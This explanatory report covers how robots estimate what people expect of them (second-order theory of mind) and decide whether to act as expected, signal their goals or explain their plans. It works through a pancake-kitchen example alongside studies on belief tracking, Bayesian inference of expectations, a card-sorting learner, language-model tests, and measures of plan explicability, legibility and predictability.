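# How robots model what people expect of them and explain their plans

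## The robot's plan and the person's expectation of it

Human-aware planning is a branch of artificial intelligence for robots and programs that act around people. An ordinary planning program takes a description of the world and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions. A human-aware planner also estimates what the person nearby expects the robot to do, and uses that estimate to decide how to act and what to explain. The equivalent skill in humans is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour.

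A robot and a person are making pancakes. The person learned to make a well in the flour and drop the eggs into it, so they expect the robot to start with the flour. Instead, the robot cracks the eggs into the empty bowl, and the person stops and asks why.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) observe in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that people ask for explanations when behaviour departs from their model of whoever is acting, even if the behaviour is good. Their example is a toddler who plays an optimal chess move. A useful explanation of a robot's behaviour therefore depends on what the person believed about the robot as well as what the robot was doing.

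### Orders of theory of mind

Psychologists grade theory of mind by how many layers of "thinks that" a thought contains. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, illustrate the grades with a newspaper on a table. In the kitchen they look like this:

- **Zeroth order:** there is no flour in the bowl.
- **First order:** the robot thinks that the person wants pancakes.
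- **Second order:** the robot thinks that the person thinks that the robot intends to add the flour first.

Saying that a robot "thinks" something is shorthand for saying that it stores an estimate. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) cites a definition of theory of mind by Penn and Povinelli that is broad enough to allow this usage. It covers any system that predicts or explains behaviour by postulating unobservable inner states that help cause that behaviour.

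The robot appears twice in the second-order sentence, once as the one estimating and once as the one whose intention the observer is estimating. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) adds brackets to separate the levels: "R thinks that [O thinks that R's goal is G]", where R is the robot and O is the observer.

Papers number these orders differently, so counting the minds in a sentence is safer than relying on its label. *ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark for language models, labels "A thinks that X" first-order and "B thinks that A thinks X" second-order, while Arslan and colleagues would call the same sentences zero-order and first-order.

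People also find the extra layer hard. Children usually pass first-order false-belief tests at about four and second-order ones between five and seven. When Arslan and colleagues tested 89 Turkish children, the main predictor of second-order success was a memory task that required processing information while remembering it. They propose that children have to work through nested beliefs one after another, and that memory limits their ability to do so.

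### What a plan is

Sreedharan and colleagues define a planning model as five parts, ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is the set of facts that can be true or false, A is the set of available actions, I is the set of facts that are true at the start, G is the goal, and C is the cost of each action. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

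If s is the set of facts true at some moment, the robot can execute action a only when s contains all of a's preconditions, written pre(a) ⊆ s. The action then removes the facts it makes false, dels(a), and adds the facts it makes true, adds(a), so the new set of true facts is (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a).

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if the robot can execute each action when it reaches it and the final state satisfies the goal. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

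The pancake kitchen has six actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add flour | none | flour in bowl | nothing |
| Add sugar | none | sugar in bowl | nothing |
| Add eggs | none | eggs in bowl | nothing |
| Whisk | flour, sugar and eggs in bowl | batter in bowl | flour, sugar and eggs in bowl (as separate ingredients) |
| Heat pan | none | pan hot | nothing |
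| Pour | batter in bowl, pan hot | batter in pan | batter in bowl |

At the start, the bowl is empty and the pan is cold, so none of these facts is true. The goal is batter in the pan. The robot can do all six actions, and the person can take over any of them. Each action has a weight of one, and the plan with the lowest total weight uses each action once, for a total of six (the weights are illustrative and the sum is the author's own arithmetic).

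Flour, sugar and eggs have to be added before whisking, and whisking and heating have to come before pouring. The table imposes no other order, so the robot can choose from several. In the opening scene, it adds the eggs, then the flour, then the sugar, whisks, heats the pan and pours. The planner picked this plan from several equally efficient ones, and could just as well have returned one that starts with the flour.

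The example is based on a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). In it, Sveta Paster Shainkopf and Reuth Mirsky point out that eggs, flour and sugar can go into pancake mix in any order.

### Three models, and two ways to be wrong

The table above, with its initial facts, costs and goal, is the robot's model, M_R. The robot plans from it.

The person's model of the robot, M_H, consists of the facts, actions, costs and goal that the person attributes to the robot. In this kitchen, M_H differs from M_R only in that the person thinks "add eggs" has a precondition, flour in bowl. Under M_H, the robot's plan fails at the first step, so the robot seems to the person to be doing something its own recipe doesn't allow.

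The third model is the robot's estimate of M_H, written M̂_H. The robot has M_R in memory but no direct access to M_H, so it must assume M̂_H or infer it from evidence about the person.

The same letters can mean different things in different papers. Sreedharan and colleagues use M^H for the person's model of their own abilities, and give the person's model of the robot, written M_H here, a separate symbol. They also stress that the robot can execute plans from M_R, whereas M_H only describes what the person expects and may contain plans that the robot could never carry out.

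What M̂_H can express depends on how the designer builds it. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) gives the second-order model the same parts as the robot's own model (predicates, actions, initial state, goal and objects) but attaches probabilities only to the initial facts and the goal. Such a model can represent a person who thinks the pan is already hot, but not one who, like the person in the pancake kitchen, is mistaken about what an action requires.

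Persiani and Hellström treat second-order theory of mind as a function T that turns the robot's planning model into the observer's version of it, so that M̂_H = T(M_R). T can replace the robot's actions and facts with the ones the observer uses. But they assume that every plan the robot computes has exactly one valid description in the observer's model, specifically to exclude cases where the two models need reconciling. If T captured this person correctly, the eggs-first plan would break that assumption, and the robot would need to explain the plan or choose a different one.

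The person's model of the robot can be wrong (M_H differs from M_R), and so can the robot's estimate of that model (M̂_H differs from M_H). *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry* allows for the second error by using separate variables, which need not match, for the intention an observer infers and the intention the actor believes the observer inferred.

Both errors occurred in the opening scene. The person thought the eggs needed flour under them. The robot's M̂_H was a copy of M_R, so the robot predicted no surprise and had no reason to speak. If M̂_H had contained the extra precondition, the robot could have started with the flour without extra work, or explained its plan in a sentence before cracking the first egg.

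The robot's error can also occur alone. If the person knows that the ingredients can go in any order, but M̂_H represents the person as believing that flour must go first, the robot explains something the person already knows. If the person is actually mistaken about the sugar, but M̂_H attributes to them a mistake about the flour, the robot corrects a belief they never held and leaves the real mistake in place.

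*Understandable Robots* (Kumar, 2021), a doctoral research proposal, describes a model by Hellström and Bensch in which a robot communicates to reduce the gap between its own state of mind and the person's model of it. For instance, a robot that stops for an obstacle flashes a red light at a bystander who expects it to keep moving. The aim is sensible, but the robot can only measure the gap between M_R, its own state of mind, and M̂_H, its estimate of the person's model. If the bystander has already seen the obstacle and M̂_H does not reflect this, the light gives them no new information.

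In another of Kumar's examples, a person sends a robot for a glass, and it mistakenly heads for the cabinet of plates. The person is again surprised, and rightly so. The robot should turn around, and trying to correct the person's model would only make things worse.

*Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) reports an early measurement of how well a program can infer what a person expects a robot to do. Participants in an online game steered a character past a virtual robot. The researchers had told them beforehand which of four ways the robot would move and had checked that they understood, so the correct answer was known. Using the movements of 92 participants, the program's top guess about what the participant expected was right 45.2% of the time, against 25% by chance, so the movements gave some information about expectations. The program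 mostly confused the two robots that were safe to pass closely (one standing still, one heading for a fixed spot) with each other, or the two that were not (one moving at random, one giving chase). A robot with such an estimate might therefore know that a person is wary of it without knowing what they think it will do.

Jung objects to making this kind of inference the foundation. Drawing on conversation analysis, Jung argues that people mostly establish what an action means through their responses to each other, rather than by decoding each other's hidden states. A person asking "why?" is then a normal part of working together, and designers should concentrate on robots that notice the pause and repair the misunderstanding. Jung expects the theory-of-mind approach to plateau rather than fail outright.

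The objection is partly right in the kitchen example, since the person's question is probably the best evidence about M_H that the robot will get. But a good reply still has to pick out the fact the person was missing, which requires at least a rough estimate of M_H. Jung's counterexample is language models, which produce sensible responses by predicting a plausible next move. But a plausible reply could still be false, as "Eggs mix better that way" would be here, because the robot started with the eggs for an unrelated reason.

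### How much "second-order" covers

Researchers use the term for systems of very different strength. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, use it for a fully nested belief. Their virtual learner tries to work out a card-sorting rule from a human teacher's examples. It keeps a belief about the rule and several candidate models of the teacher, each containing a model of what the teacher thinks the learner knows. The framework is an interactive POMDP, a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty in which the situation includes other agents' beliefs. Solving such a model in full is intractable, so the researchers use it only to track beliefs.

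When the teacher's choice of cards suggests that the teacher is wrong about what the learner knows, the learner points this out. For example, it says that the teacher seems to want it to know that the rule is about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill. In a study that analysed data from 30 people, teachers chose more informative cards after these two-part statements than after those from learners without the nested model. They also rated the feedback as more useful (3.62 against 3.14). Their confidence in the two kinds of learner did not differ significantly, and many found the learners hard to tell apart. This is decent evidence that a nested model can improve what an agent says, though the task was small and the agent was on a screen.

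Brooks and Szafir define second-order mental modelling as a robot's belief about a person's model of the robot. Their sense of the term is weaker because the person's model is only a rule from situations to movements, such as "it chases me", and the person ascribes no beliefs to the robot.

Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky's pancake paper uses the term "second-order theory of mind" most loosely. They say that a robot achieves it by generating explanations and communicating its intent, but they describe no separate estimate of what the listener believes about the robot. Their framework is a proposal, and they leave trials on physical robots to future work.

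From here on, second-order theory of mind means that the robot keeps an M̂_H and that its behaviour depends on it. The test is whether changing only M̂_H, with M_R held fixed, changes what the robot does or says. A robot that reads the same recipe aloud to everyone fails, however clear the recipe. A robot that uses a simple behaviour rule like those of Brooks and Szafir passes as a limited case, because it can infer what the person expects next but not which mistaken fact lies behind the expectation.

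### Two readings of "projecting expectations back"

Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky write that second-order theory of mind lets robots "project expectations back to humans". The phrase can mean two things.

The robot might tell the person what it expects of them: "I expect you to heat the pan while I whisk." Or it might correct what the person expects of the robot: "I can add the eggs first; the flour only has to be in before I whisk." The paper supports both readings. It raises the problem of a robot having to list every permutation of the user's plan that it considers feasible, which concerns the person's actions, but it also mentions robots explaining their own reasoning.

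The two messages draw on different models. The message about the pan comes from the robot's model of the person's plan. The robot uses M̂_H only to decide whether to send that message, which it should do if it estimates that the person does not know the robot is counting on them. The message about the eggs comes from comparing M_R with M̂_H, so an error in M̂_H can make the content wrong as well as the timing. A robot that only says "I expect you to heat the pan" may well get the pan heated, but the person will still be unsure about the eggs. Unless the person's own actions are at issue, "projecting expectations back" will mean correcting the person's expectation of the robot's plan.

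## Estimating what a person expects the robot to do

In the kitchen, M̂_H was wrong because it was a copy of the robot's own recipe. To improve the estimate, the robot needs evidence about the person. It can ask them, track what they have seen, watch what they do, or use data about how other people and robots have behaved, though each method relies on an assumption that can be wrong.

| Method | What it assumes | How it goes wrong |
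|---|---|---|
| Asking | The person can put their expectation into words | The question interrupts, and the answer may leave out the mistaken fact |
| Simulating beliefs from what the person has seen | The robot knows what the person believed at the start and what they noticed | Nothing corrects a wrong starting belief |
| Tracking beliefs in epistemic logic | The robot sees every relevant event and who witnessed it | One missed event makes later answers wrong |
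| Inferring beliefs from actions | The person acts sensibly on their beliefs, and the robot knows their goal | Different beliefs can lead to the same action |
| Learning from recorded interactions | Patterns in past behaviour match what people predict | The program learns what robots did instead of what people expected |
| Consulting a language model | The model answers as the person would | Small changes to the question can change the answer |

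Brooks and Szafir spend one sentence on asking the person directly, which they dismiss as intrusive and potentially inefficient. That seems too quick for a kitchen, where a question takes a few seconds. Knowing what to ask is harder. If the robot asks "What do you expect me to add first?", a person who believes the flour has to go in before the eggs will say "The flour", but so will someone who merely likes to start with flour. "Does anything have to go in before the eggs?" would reveal the extra precondition, but the robot would only have reason to ask it if it already suspected one. The robot can leave some of these questions until it explains its plan, since the person's replies to the explanation also reveal what they believe.

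### Working from what the person has seen

A robot can estimate what a person expects without asking, by simulating the person. It starts with an assumed belief and updates it whenever the person sees something relevant. Brooks and Szafir call this open-loop modelling, because the robot never checks the result against what the person does.

Persiani and Hellström's planner is a recent example. It looks for legible plans, whose early steps show which of several goals the robot has. Once the designer has built the model of the observer, the planner needs no further outside input. This is convenient if the model is accurate, but if it isn't, the robot has no way to detect the error.

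Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, simulated a person's beliefs about a room. Their virtual robot tidies away a ball and a teddy bear. The program keeps a probability for each arrangement of the toys the person might believe is the real one. When the person sees something new, the program multiplies each probability by how likely that observation would be under that arrangement, allows for any change the robot's action made, and rescales the results to add up to one.

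The researchers then hid the room in fog and swapped the toys, so a participant who asked for the ball was now sending the robot to the teddy bear. One version of the robot accounted for both the participant's choice of toy and their beliefs. When it found the wrong toy, it told the participant that someone had moved things and asked what to do. The other versions accounted for beliefs only, choice only, or neither.

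Each of 110 online participants saw one version. They rated the two belief-tracking versions as more transparent, a score combining how well they understood the robot, how well they could predict it, and how much it behaved as they expected. But only those two versions mentioned the swap. The version that considered choice alone said it was picking up the object the participant had suggested, which was untrue after the swap. A robot with no model of beliefs, programmed to report every moved toy, might have scored just as well. The researchers also illustrated the program's belief estimates on two scenarios, but these don't show how closely the estimates matched what participants believed.

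In the pancake kitchen, the person may have watched the robot start with the eggs last Sunday and seen the pancakes turn out fine. A simulation would then lower the probability that they think flour must come first. But they may have been looking at their phone, or they may have seen the eggs go in and decided the robot was lucky. In either case, their belief would not have changed as the simulation predicts.

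### Keeping track of false beliefs with logic

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, offers a stricter way to track what each person believes. In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander describe a system they built for Pepper, a humanoid robot. The system stores a set of possible worlds, each a complete list of what is true in that world, and records which worlds each person considers possible. A person believes a statement if it is true in every world they consider possible.

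In the standard test case, person A puts a red cube in box 1 and leaves the room, and person B then moves it to box 2. To process B's move, the program makes two copies of its current worlds and changes the cube's position in one of them. It then links B, who saw the move, to the changed copy, and A, who did not, to the unchanged one. The cube is now in box 2 in the actual world, but in box 1 in the only world that A considers possible.

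The same operation also produces beliefs about beliefs. In a task with three people, A and B each move the cube to box 2 while the other is out of the room, and C moves it back to box 1 between those moves. A and B both end up knowing that the cube is in box 2, but each wrongly thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot correctly answered questions about these beliefs, although the researchers had not programmed it for that task.

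They also tested the simpler task with 50 people who had not met the robot before. The robot identified the false belief in all 25 trials, but in most of them the participants had to repeat at least one action because the cameras had missed it, usually because a cube had moved too fast. Although the perfect score is good evidence for the logic, it is poor evidence that the robot would manage in a home, where people won't repeat actions that the cameras miss.

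The robot's estimate of what a person believes can by itself determine whether the robot speaks. If someone says they have come for the red cube, the robot tells them where the cube is only if it estimates that they have a false belief about its location.

The robot tracks beliefs about cubes and about other people's beliefs, though, but not beliefs about its own plan. The designers could add a statement such as "eggs need flour under them" to the logic, but the program would still need an event to explain how the person came to believe it, and the person probably learned it years ago in someone else's kitchen. The system also assumes that the robot is never mistaken. The robot can tell someone where the cube is, but this form of logic cannot represent that person discovering that their belief was false and giving it up.

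### Inferring the expectation from what the person does

A robot can infer people's beliefs about it from their behaviour, even if it never saw how they formed those beliefs. Brooks and Szafir give the example of people walking past a robot arm that is putting objects into a box. Someone who is confident that the arm will stay near the box takes the short path beside it, while someone who thinks it might swing out gives it more room. Both want to get past, but their routes differ because they have different models of the robot.

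To calculate this, the researchers use a simplified interactive partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the framework behind Callaghan and colleagues' virtual learner. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent assigns probabilities to the possible situations and updates them with each observation. The interactive version replaces each situation s with a pair ⟨s, m⟩, where m is a model of the other agent. In the full version, m can itself be an interactive POMDP that contains a model of the first agent, and so on.

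Brooks and Szafir remove most of this machinery. They assume that the person and the robot both see the whole environment, and they reduce the person's model of the robot, m_R, to a rule that says how the robot will move in each situation. The calculation then has four steps:

1. For each candidate m_R, work out Q(⟨s, m_R⟩, a), the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s if the robot follows m_R. Rewards further in the future count for less.
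2. Turn the values into probabilities with p(a | s, m_R) = exp(Q) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities of all the actions add up to one. The person usually chooses the better action but sometimes doesn't.
3. Multiply the probabilities of all the actions the person took. The product is p(ξ | m_R), the probability of the whole path ξ under that candidate.
4. Apply Bayes' rule, p(m_R | ξ) = p(ξ | m_R) p(m_R) / p(ξ), to get the probability of each candidate given the path.

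Suppose the robot is whisking, and the person walks past it to the cupboard. They make a wide detour with probability 0.8 if they think the arm may swing out and 0.2 if they think it will stay over the bowl. These numbers and the results computed from them, here and below, are this report's own illustration. The exp(Q) rule gives 0.8 when Q is about 1.39 higher for the wide path than for the narrow one, because exp(1.39) is about 4 and 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

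If both beliefs start out equally likely, one detour raises the probability that the person is worried about the arm to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80.

A second detour raises it to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94.

The jump to 0.94 depends on treating the second detour as independent evidence. But some people keep their distance from everything and would make both detours whatever they believed about the arm. The method also assumes that the person's model of the robot stays the same, so it cannot account for someone who relaxes after passing safely the first time.

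The same calculation is much less conclusive about the eggs. The two candidates are a person who thinks the ingredients can go in any order and a person who thinks flour must precede eggs. One morning the person starts the batter themselves, choosing at random among the ingredients their model allows. Without the flour rule, they start with each of the three ingredients one time in three, but with it they start with flour half the time and sugar half the time. Seeing either flour or sugar go in first therefore raises the probability of the flour rule from 0.50 to only 0.60. Three such mornings raise it to 0.77, while one morning that starts with eggs rules it out.

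A robot could watch someone cook for days and still be unsure what they expect about the flour. If the person asked "why?", that would be far stronger evidence, but the robot would get it only after surprising them.

Brooks and Szafir tested the method with 102 people in the online game described earlier. Each person had to reach a goal on the far side of the robot five times under each of the robot's four strategies.

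The researchers used data from ten participants to set the rewards in the program's calculation (30 for reaching the goal, minus 3 for each move) and tested it on data from the other 92. The program ranked the right strategy first in 45.2% of cases and in its top two in 78.5%, compared with 50% by chance. When the right strategy was in the top two, the program ranked it first only about 58% of the time (this report's calculation), not much better than choosing between the two at random. This fits the program's tendency to confuse robots that were equally safe to pass.

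The test conditions were also favourable. The program chose among four strategies that always included the correct one, and the researchers had made sure that participants had accurate models of the robot. A person with a mistaken model may well behave less consistently.

### When the person's goal is also unknown

The detour calculation took for granted that the person was going to the cupboard. Suppose they might instead be going to the sink, which is off to one side. The natural way to the sink follows the same wide path, so a person going there takes it with probability 0.9 whatever they think of the arm. If the cupboard and the sink are equally likely at first, and the person is heading for the same place on every trip, the estimates change as follows:

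| Wide detours seen | Probability that the person thinks the arm may swing, goal known to be the cupboard | Same probability, goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.61 |

When the robot doesn't know the person's goal, more detours hardly help. They increasingly suggest that the person is going to the sink, and a trip to the sink is no evidence of what they expect the arm to do. After enough detours, the estimate drifts back towards even odds. Seeing where the person ends up would help. Once they open the cupboard, the robot can give the detours full weight as evidence.

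When the goal is unknown, Brooks and Szafir assign a probability to every combination of goal and robot model. The probability of a particular robot model is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations that include it, and the probability of a goal is calculated the same way.

The researchers used the joint calculation only to guess goals. It performed about as well as a simpler program that assumed the participant saw the robot as a stationary obstacle, though they had expected it to do better. The simpler program was slightly ahead early in each run and the joint one slightly ahead later, with no significant difference at the end. The 45.2% result came from runs in which the program was given the goal. The study therefore shows that people's movements carry some information about what they expect of a robot when their goal is known, but it doesn't establish how much they carry when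 the goal is unknown.

The researchers suggest combining their method with simulation. The robot would first update its estimate of the person's beliefs using what the person had seen, then correct that estimate using what the person did. It would no longer need to know the person's starting belief exactly or assume that this belief never changed.

### Learning from recorded interactions

Writing candidate models by hand works for four strategies in a grid, but it is harder on a road, where a car can do many things. In *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to find the candidates. They assume that people recognise a pattern, such as "it's merging", and make rough predictions from it rather than forecasting the robot's exact movements.

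The network's encoder compresses the recent movements of a person and a robot into one of a small number of codes, and its decoder uses the code and the current positions to predict the robot's next actions. With three slots per code and two possible values per slot, there are only eight codes, so each has to cover a broad type of behaviour. In a highway simulation, the codes came to represent merging left, merging right and staying in lane, although the researchers hadn't labelled any of these behaviours.

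The researchers compared the network's predictions with those of 22 participants. In each trial, participants watched four complete interactions and part of another, then predicted the robot's next three moves from five different starting positions. The directions the network predicted were significantly closer to the participants' than those predicted by a standard network that compresses movements into a continuous range of codes. But on an obstacle course, with one code, the network predicted that the robot would go to the bottom-right goal, while participants sometimes expected the bottom-left one.

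This result is useful, but the training data contain no human predictions. Parekh and colleagues trained the network to reproduce what the robot did, and they rely on the coarseness of the codes to make its output resemble what people expect. A kitchen robot trained this way on its own recordings would learn that it usually starts with the eggs, and would then predict that the person expects eggs first. That prediction might be right for someone who has watched the robot cook many times, as the participants had watched four interactions before each prediction, but it would be wrong for the person in the kitchen.

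A further test on recorded traffic does not fill this gap. The network again did better than the standard one, but the researchers scored both against how the cars actually moved, and nobody had recorded what the other drivers expected.

### A learner that models its teacher

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025) first proposed their virtual learner, which estimates what its teacher thinks it knows, in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*. In that version, the mistaken beliefs come from how rational the teacher and the learner consider each other. The 2026 version includes two specific habits of human reasoning and a test with real teachers.

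The teacher sorts cards into two bins according to a secret rule. Each card has a colour, fill, number and shape, with three possible values for each. A rule might put red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, and let green ones go in either. After each card, the learner states a guess about the rule. The teacher tries to end the session when they think the learner knows the rule.

One of the two habits is the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles what one has in mind. Someone teaching the red-and-blue rule keeps placing red and blue cards and neglects the cards that would show that shape and number don't matter. The other is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. The teacher comes to expect statements about red and blue and is less prepared for one about diamonds.

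The learner's candidate models of the teacher differ in how much the teacher relies on these habits. In a biased model, the teacher overestimates how much the learner has gained from a card that resembles the rule. Whenever the real teacher places a card, the program gives more weight to the candidates that predicted it. This resembles Brooks and Szafir's method.

The learner makes the two-part statements described earlier only when what it knows differs by more than a set threshold from what the teacher probably thinks it knows. Otherwise, it makes a single statement about the part of the rule where more information would help it most.

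In simulations with a biased teacher, the program gave the correct teacher model a probability of 0.99 by the end. It also raised at least one false alarm, with a simulated teacher who had neither bias. On the fifth turn, it suggested that the teacher wanted it to know that squiggles belonged in bin 1, although the rule put diamonds there.

For the user study, the researchers recruited 35 people. They excluded three who had misunderstood the task and two whose software had failed, leaving 30. Everyone taught three learners, in an order that varied between participants. Two of the learners had no model of the teacher and so could not comment on the teacher's intentions. To keep the amount of information similar, both sometimes made two statements about the rule instead of one. The "borrowed timing" learner did this whenever the second-order model would have made a two-part statement, and the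 "random timing" learner did it at random moments. Participants could earn an extra dollar by stopping as soon as the learner knew the rule.

The main measure was how informative each card was, as a share of what the best available card would have offered at that point.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Informativeness of the card after a single statement | Higher with the second-order learner than with random timing (p < 0.0006), and higher with borrowed timing than with random timing (p < 0.025); no significant difference reported between the second-order and borrowed-timing learners |
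| Informativeness of the card after two statements | Higher with the second-order learner than with borrowed timing (p < 0.0025) or random timing (p < 0.003) |
| Cards placed before successfully ending the session | Fewer with the second-order learner than with borrowed timing (p < 0.044), but the overall comparison was not significant (p < 0.082) |
| Premature attempts to end the session | No significant difference, though somewhat fewer with the second-order learner than with borrowed timing (p < 0.065) |
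| Surplus cards, thinking time, session length | No significant differences |
| Rated usefulness of the feedback | 3.62 for the second-order learner, 3.14 for each of the others (significant) |
| Confidence, relevance of feedback, ease and pleasantness of teaching | No significant differences |

The informativeness results separate the effect of when the learner spoke from the effect of what it said. The borrowed-timing learner had no information about the teacher, yet people taught it better than the random-timing learner, apparently because it made its double statements at better moments. The second-order learner did better still after two statements, when the content of its statements differed too.

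The researchers left the random-timing learner's first two turns out of that analysis, because informative cards are plentiful early in a session and only this learner could make two statements that early. The correction was reasonable, and the comparison with borrowed timing does not depend on it.

The evidence for faster teaching is weak. The difference in the number of cards just reaches significance for one pair of learners, in a study with many measures. The sessions did not get shorter. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that people taught the second-order learner better without realizing it. They also note that the task was simple enough for many participants to find a good strategy whichever learner they had.

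The study used a card task with no physical robot, and the learner had no plan of its own to explain. The program looked for only two habits of reasoning, which its designers had chosen in advance.

That last limit applies to the kitchen too. A program can find the belief "eggs need flour under them" only if it is among the program's candidates. Otherwise, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the candidates it has, and the robot may become confident in a wrong one.

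### Using a language model as a stand-in

A language model might remove the need for a list of candidates. Its training text contains many recipes and opinions about how to follow them, so a robot could describe its plan to the model in words and have it predict whether a person watching would find the plan strange.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this use of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. They wrote 20 descriptions of robots at work, covering five settings and four kinds of behaviour: acting as the observer expects, revealing the robot's goal, making its remaining steps easy to foresee, and hiding its goal. For each description, the model had to say whether an observer would see the robot's behaviour as the kind described.

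A hundred people answered the same questions, 20 for each setting. GPT-4's answers to the ordinary versions of the questions were close to theirs, and people mostly agreed with its explanations. On this evidence alone, GPT-4 looked like a usable substitute for a person.

The researchers then changed the descriptions slightly. In one version, they added that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got this right in only one of the 20 cases. In another, they added irrelevant information, such as a label on the robot that the observer could not read, and GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four kinds of behaviour. GPT-4 also switched between "yes" and "no" when they asked the same question ten times, but this is weaker evidence because they had set the model's randomness to its maximum.

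To test how the changes would affect people, the researchers showed 20 new participants videos of a real robot picking up a block and stepping to the left. When they blurred the robot, 75% correctly chose "can't say". When they gave it an unreadable label, 85% judged its behaviour correctly, compared with 90% without the label. The changes clearly affected people less than they affected GPT-4, but this comparison covers only one of the 20 situations.

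The failure with the unseen robot matters in the kitchen because a person whose back is turned when the robot adds the eggs has nothing to be surprised about yet. If the stand-in judged the recipe and ignored what the person saw, the robot would explain itself at the wrong moment.

Verma and colleagues used models from late 2023, so their scores don't show what current models can do. More recently, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) studied a different ability in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*. They had language-model agents and people solve colour-matching puzzles together in a two-dimensional game. Other language models then searched the records for five behaviours, including taking the partner's perspective and theory of mind. These judges consistently found the behaviours, and their labels showed fair to substantial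 agreement with those of human annotators. The people who played with the agents mostly had a good experience.

An agent can cooperate well and talk about its partner's beliefs without being able to predict what that partner expects it to do next. Shaji and colleagues cite the 2024 failures as a reason to want more robust models of mental states. Anyone who wants to use a current language model to fill in M̂_H would need to repeat the altered questions with that model and compare its answers with those of the people who will work beside the robot.

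## Choosing whether to act as expected, signal by action or explain

Suppose M̂_H now includes the person's belief that flour has to go in before eggs. The robot can start with the flour, as the person expects. It can choose actions that make its goal obvious. Or it can add the eggs first and explain that the order doesn't matter.

In the kitchen as described so far, the robot has little to decide, because starting with the flour takes no extra work. It has to weigh the options against each other only when the plan the person expects takes more work than the robot's own, or when the robot can't carry out the expected plan.

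*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) introduced measures of how well people can understand and anticipate a robot's task plan. In one example from the paper, a robot has to darken a room. It could lower the blinds or switch off the lights, but the plan that takes the least effort may be to stand in front of the window.

### Explicable, legible and predictable plans

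An explicable plan is close to one the person expects. A legible plan reveals the robot's goal early. A predictable plan lets someone who knows the goal foresee the remaining steps.

These properties come apart in the kitchen if the person doesn't know whether the robot is making pancakes or an omelette. The omelette takes four actions: add eggs, whisk, heat the pan and pour. The person applies the flour rule only to pancakes. The robot is in fact making pancakes, and the table compares its possible first actions. (The counts, like the other kitchen figures in this section, are the author's own arithmetic.)

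| First action | Expected for pancakes? | Goals it fits | Ways left to finish the pancakes, in the person's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add flour | Yes | Pancakes | 8 |
| Add sugar | Yes | Pancakes | 4 |
| Heat pan | Yes | Pancakes or omelette | 3 |
| Add eggs | No | Omelette | 0 |

Heating the pan is perfectly explicable but reveals nothing about the goal. It is also the most predictable start, because the only thing left to settle is where the sugar goes. Adding flour reveals the goal but leaves more ways to continue. Adding eggs is the worst choice. The person may not ask why, because they will probably assume they are getting an omelette and be surprised only when the flour comes out.

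A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that avoids the direct route on a grid because its arm might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour odd, but once the robot has started on it, the observer can predict the rest because there is only one way to finish.

Their formal measures follow the same distinctions. For explicability, the robot compares its plan π with each plan π′ in Π_H, the set of plans the person expects, and keeps the smallest distance:

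E(π, M_H) ∝ max over π′ in Π_H of −D(π, π′, M_H).

Legibility is proportional to 1/f, where f measures the ambiguity among the candidate models in which the plan would succeed. In the simplest case, f is the number of those models. Predictability is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of ways to complete the plan from its current point under M_H.

The surprise a robot predicts depends heavily on the choice of distance D. One option compares the sets of actions in the two plans and ignores their order. The eggs-first and flour-first plans contain the same six actions, so this distance is zero and the robot would predict no surprise. Another option compares the facts that are true after each action. The eggs-first plan differs from the closest expected plan after one of the six steps, which gives 1/6, or about 0.17. If D is the difference in cost under M_H, the distance is infinite,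 because the eggs-first plan isn't valid in the person's model. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest collecting people's ratings of plans and fitting a combination of distances to them. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a program to predict which task people would associate with each action, then used its labels to score new plans.

Explicable plans are also awkward to search for, because a plan can look sensible until its last step. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left, parks and then switches on its left indicator. A planner therefore can't judge a plan by its beginning, or stop at the first one that reaches the goal.

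### Signalling the goal through actions

Persiani and Hellström offer a way to find legible plans with ordinary planning software. Their paper was posted in 2026, but Persiani's doctoral thesis, *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions* (2022), lists it as accepted for a planning and robotics workshop in 2021.

The method assumes that an observer favours goals for which the robot's actions so far would be efficient. For each candidate goal g, the planner works out the cost of the best plan, and the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions π. The rationality ratio is

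R(π, g) = cost of the best plan for g / cost of the best plan for g that contains π.

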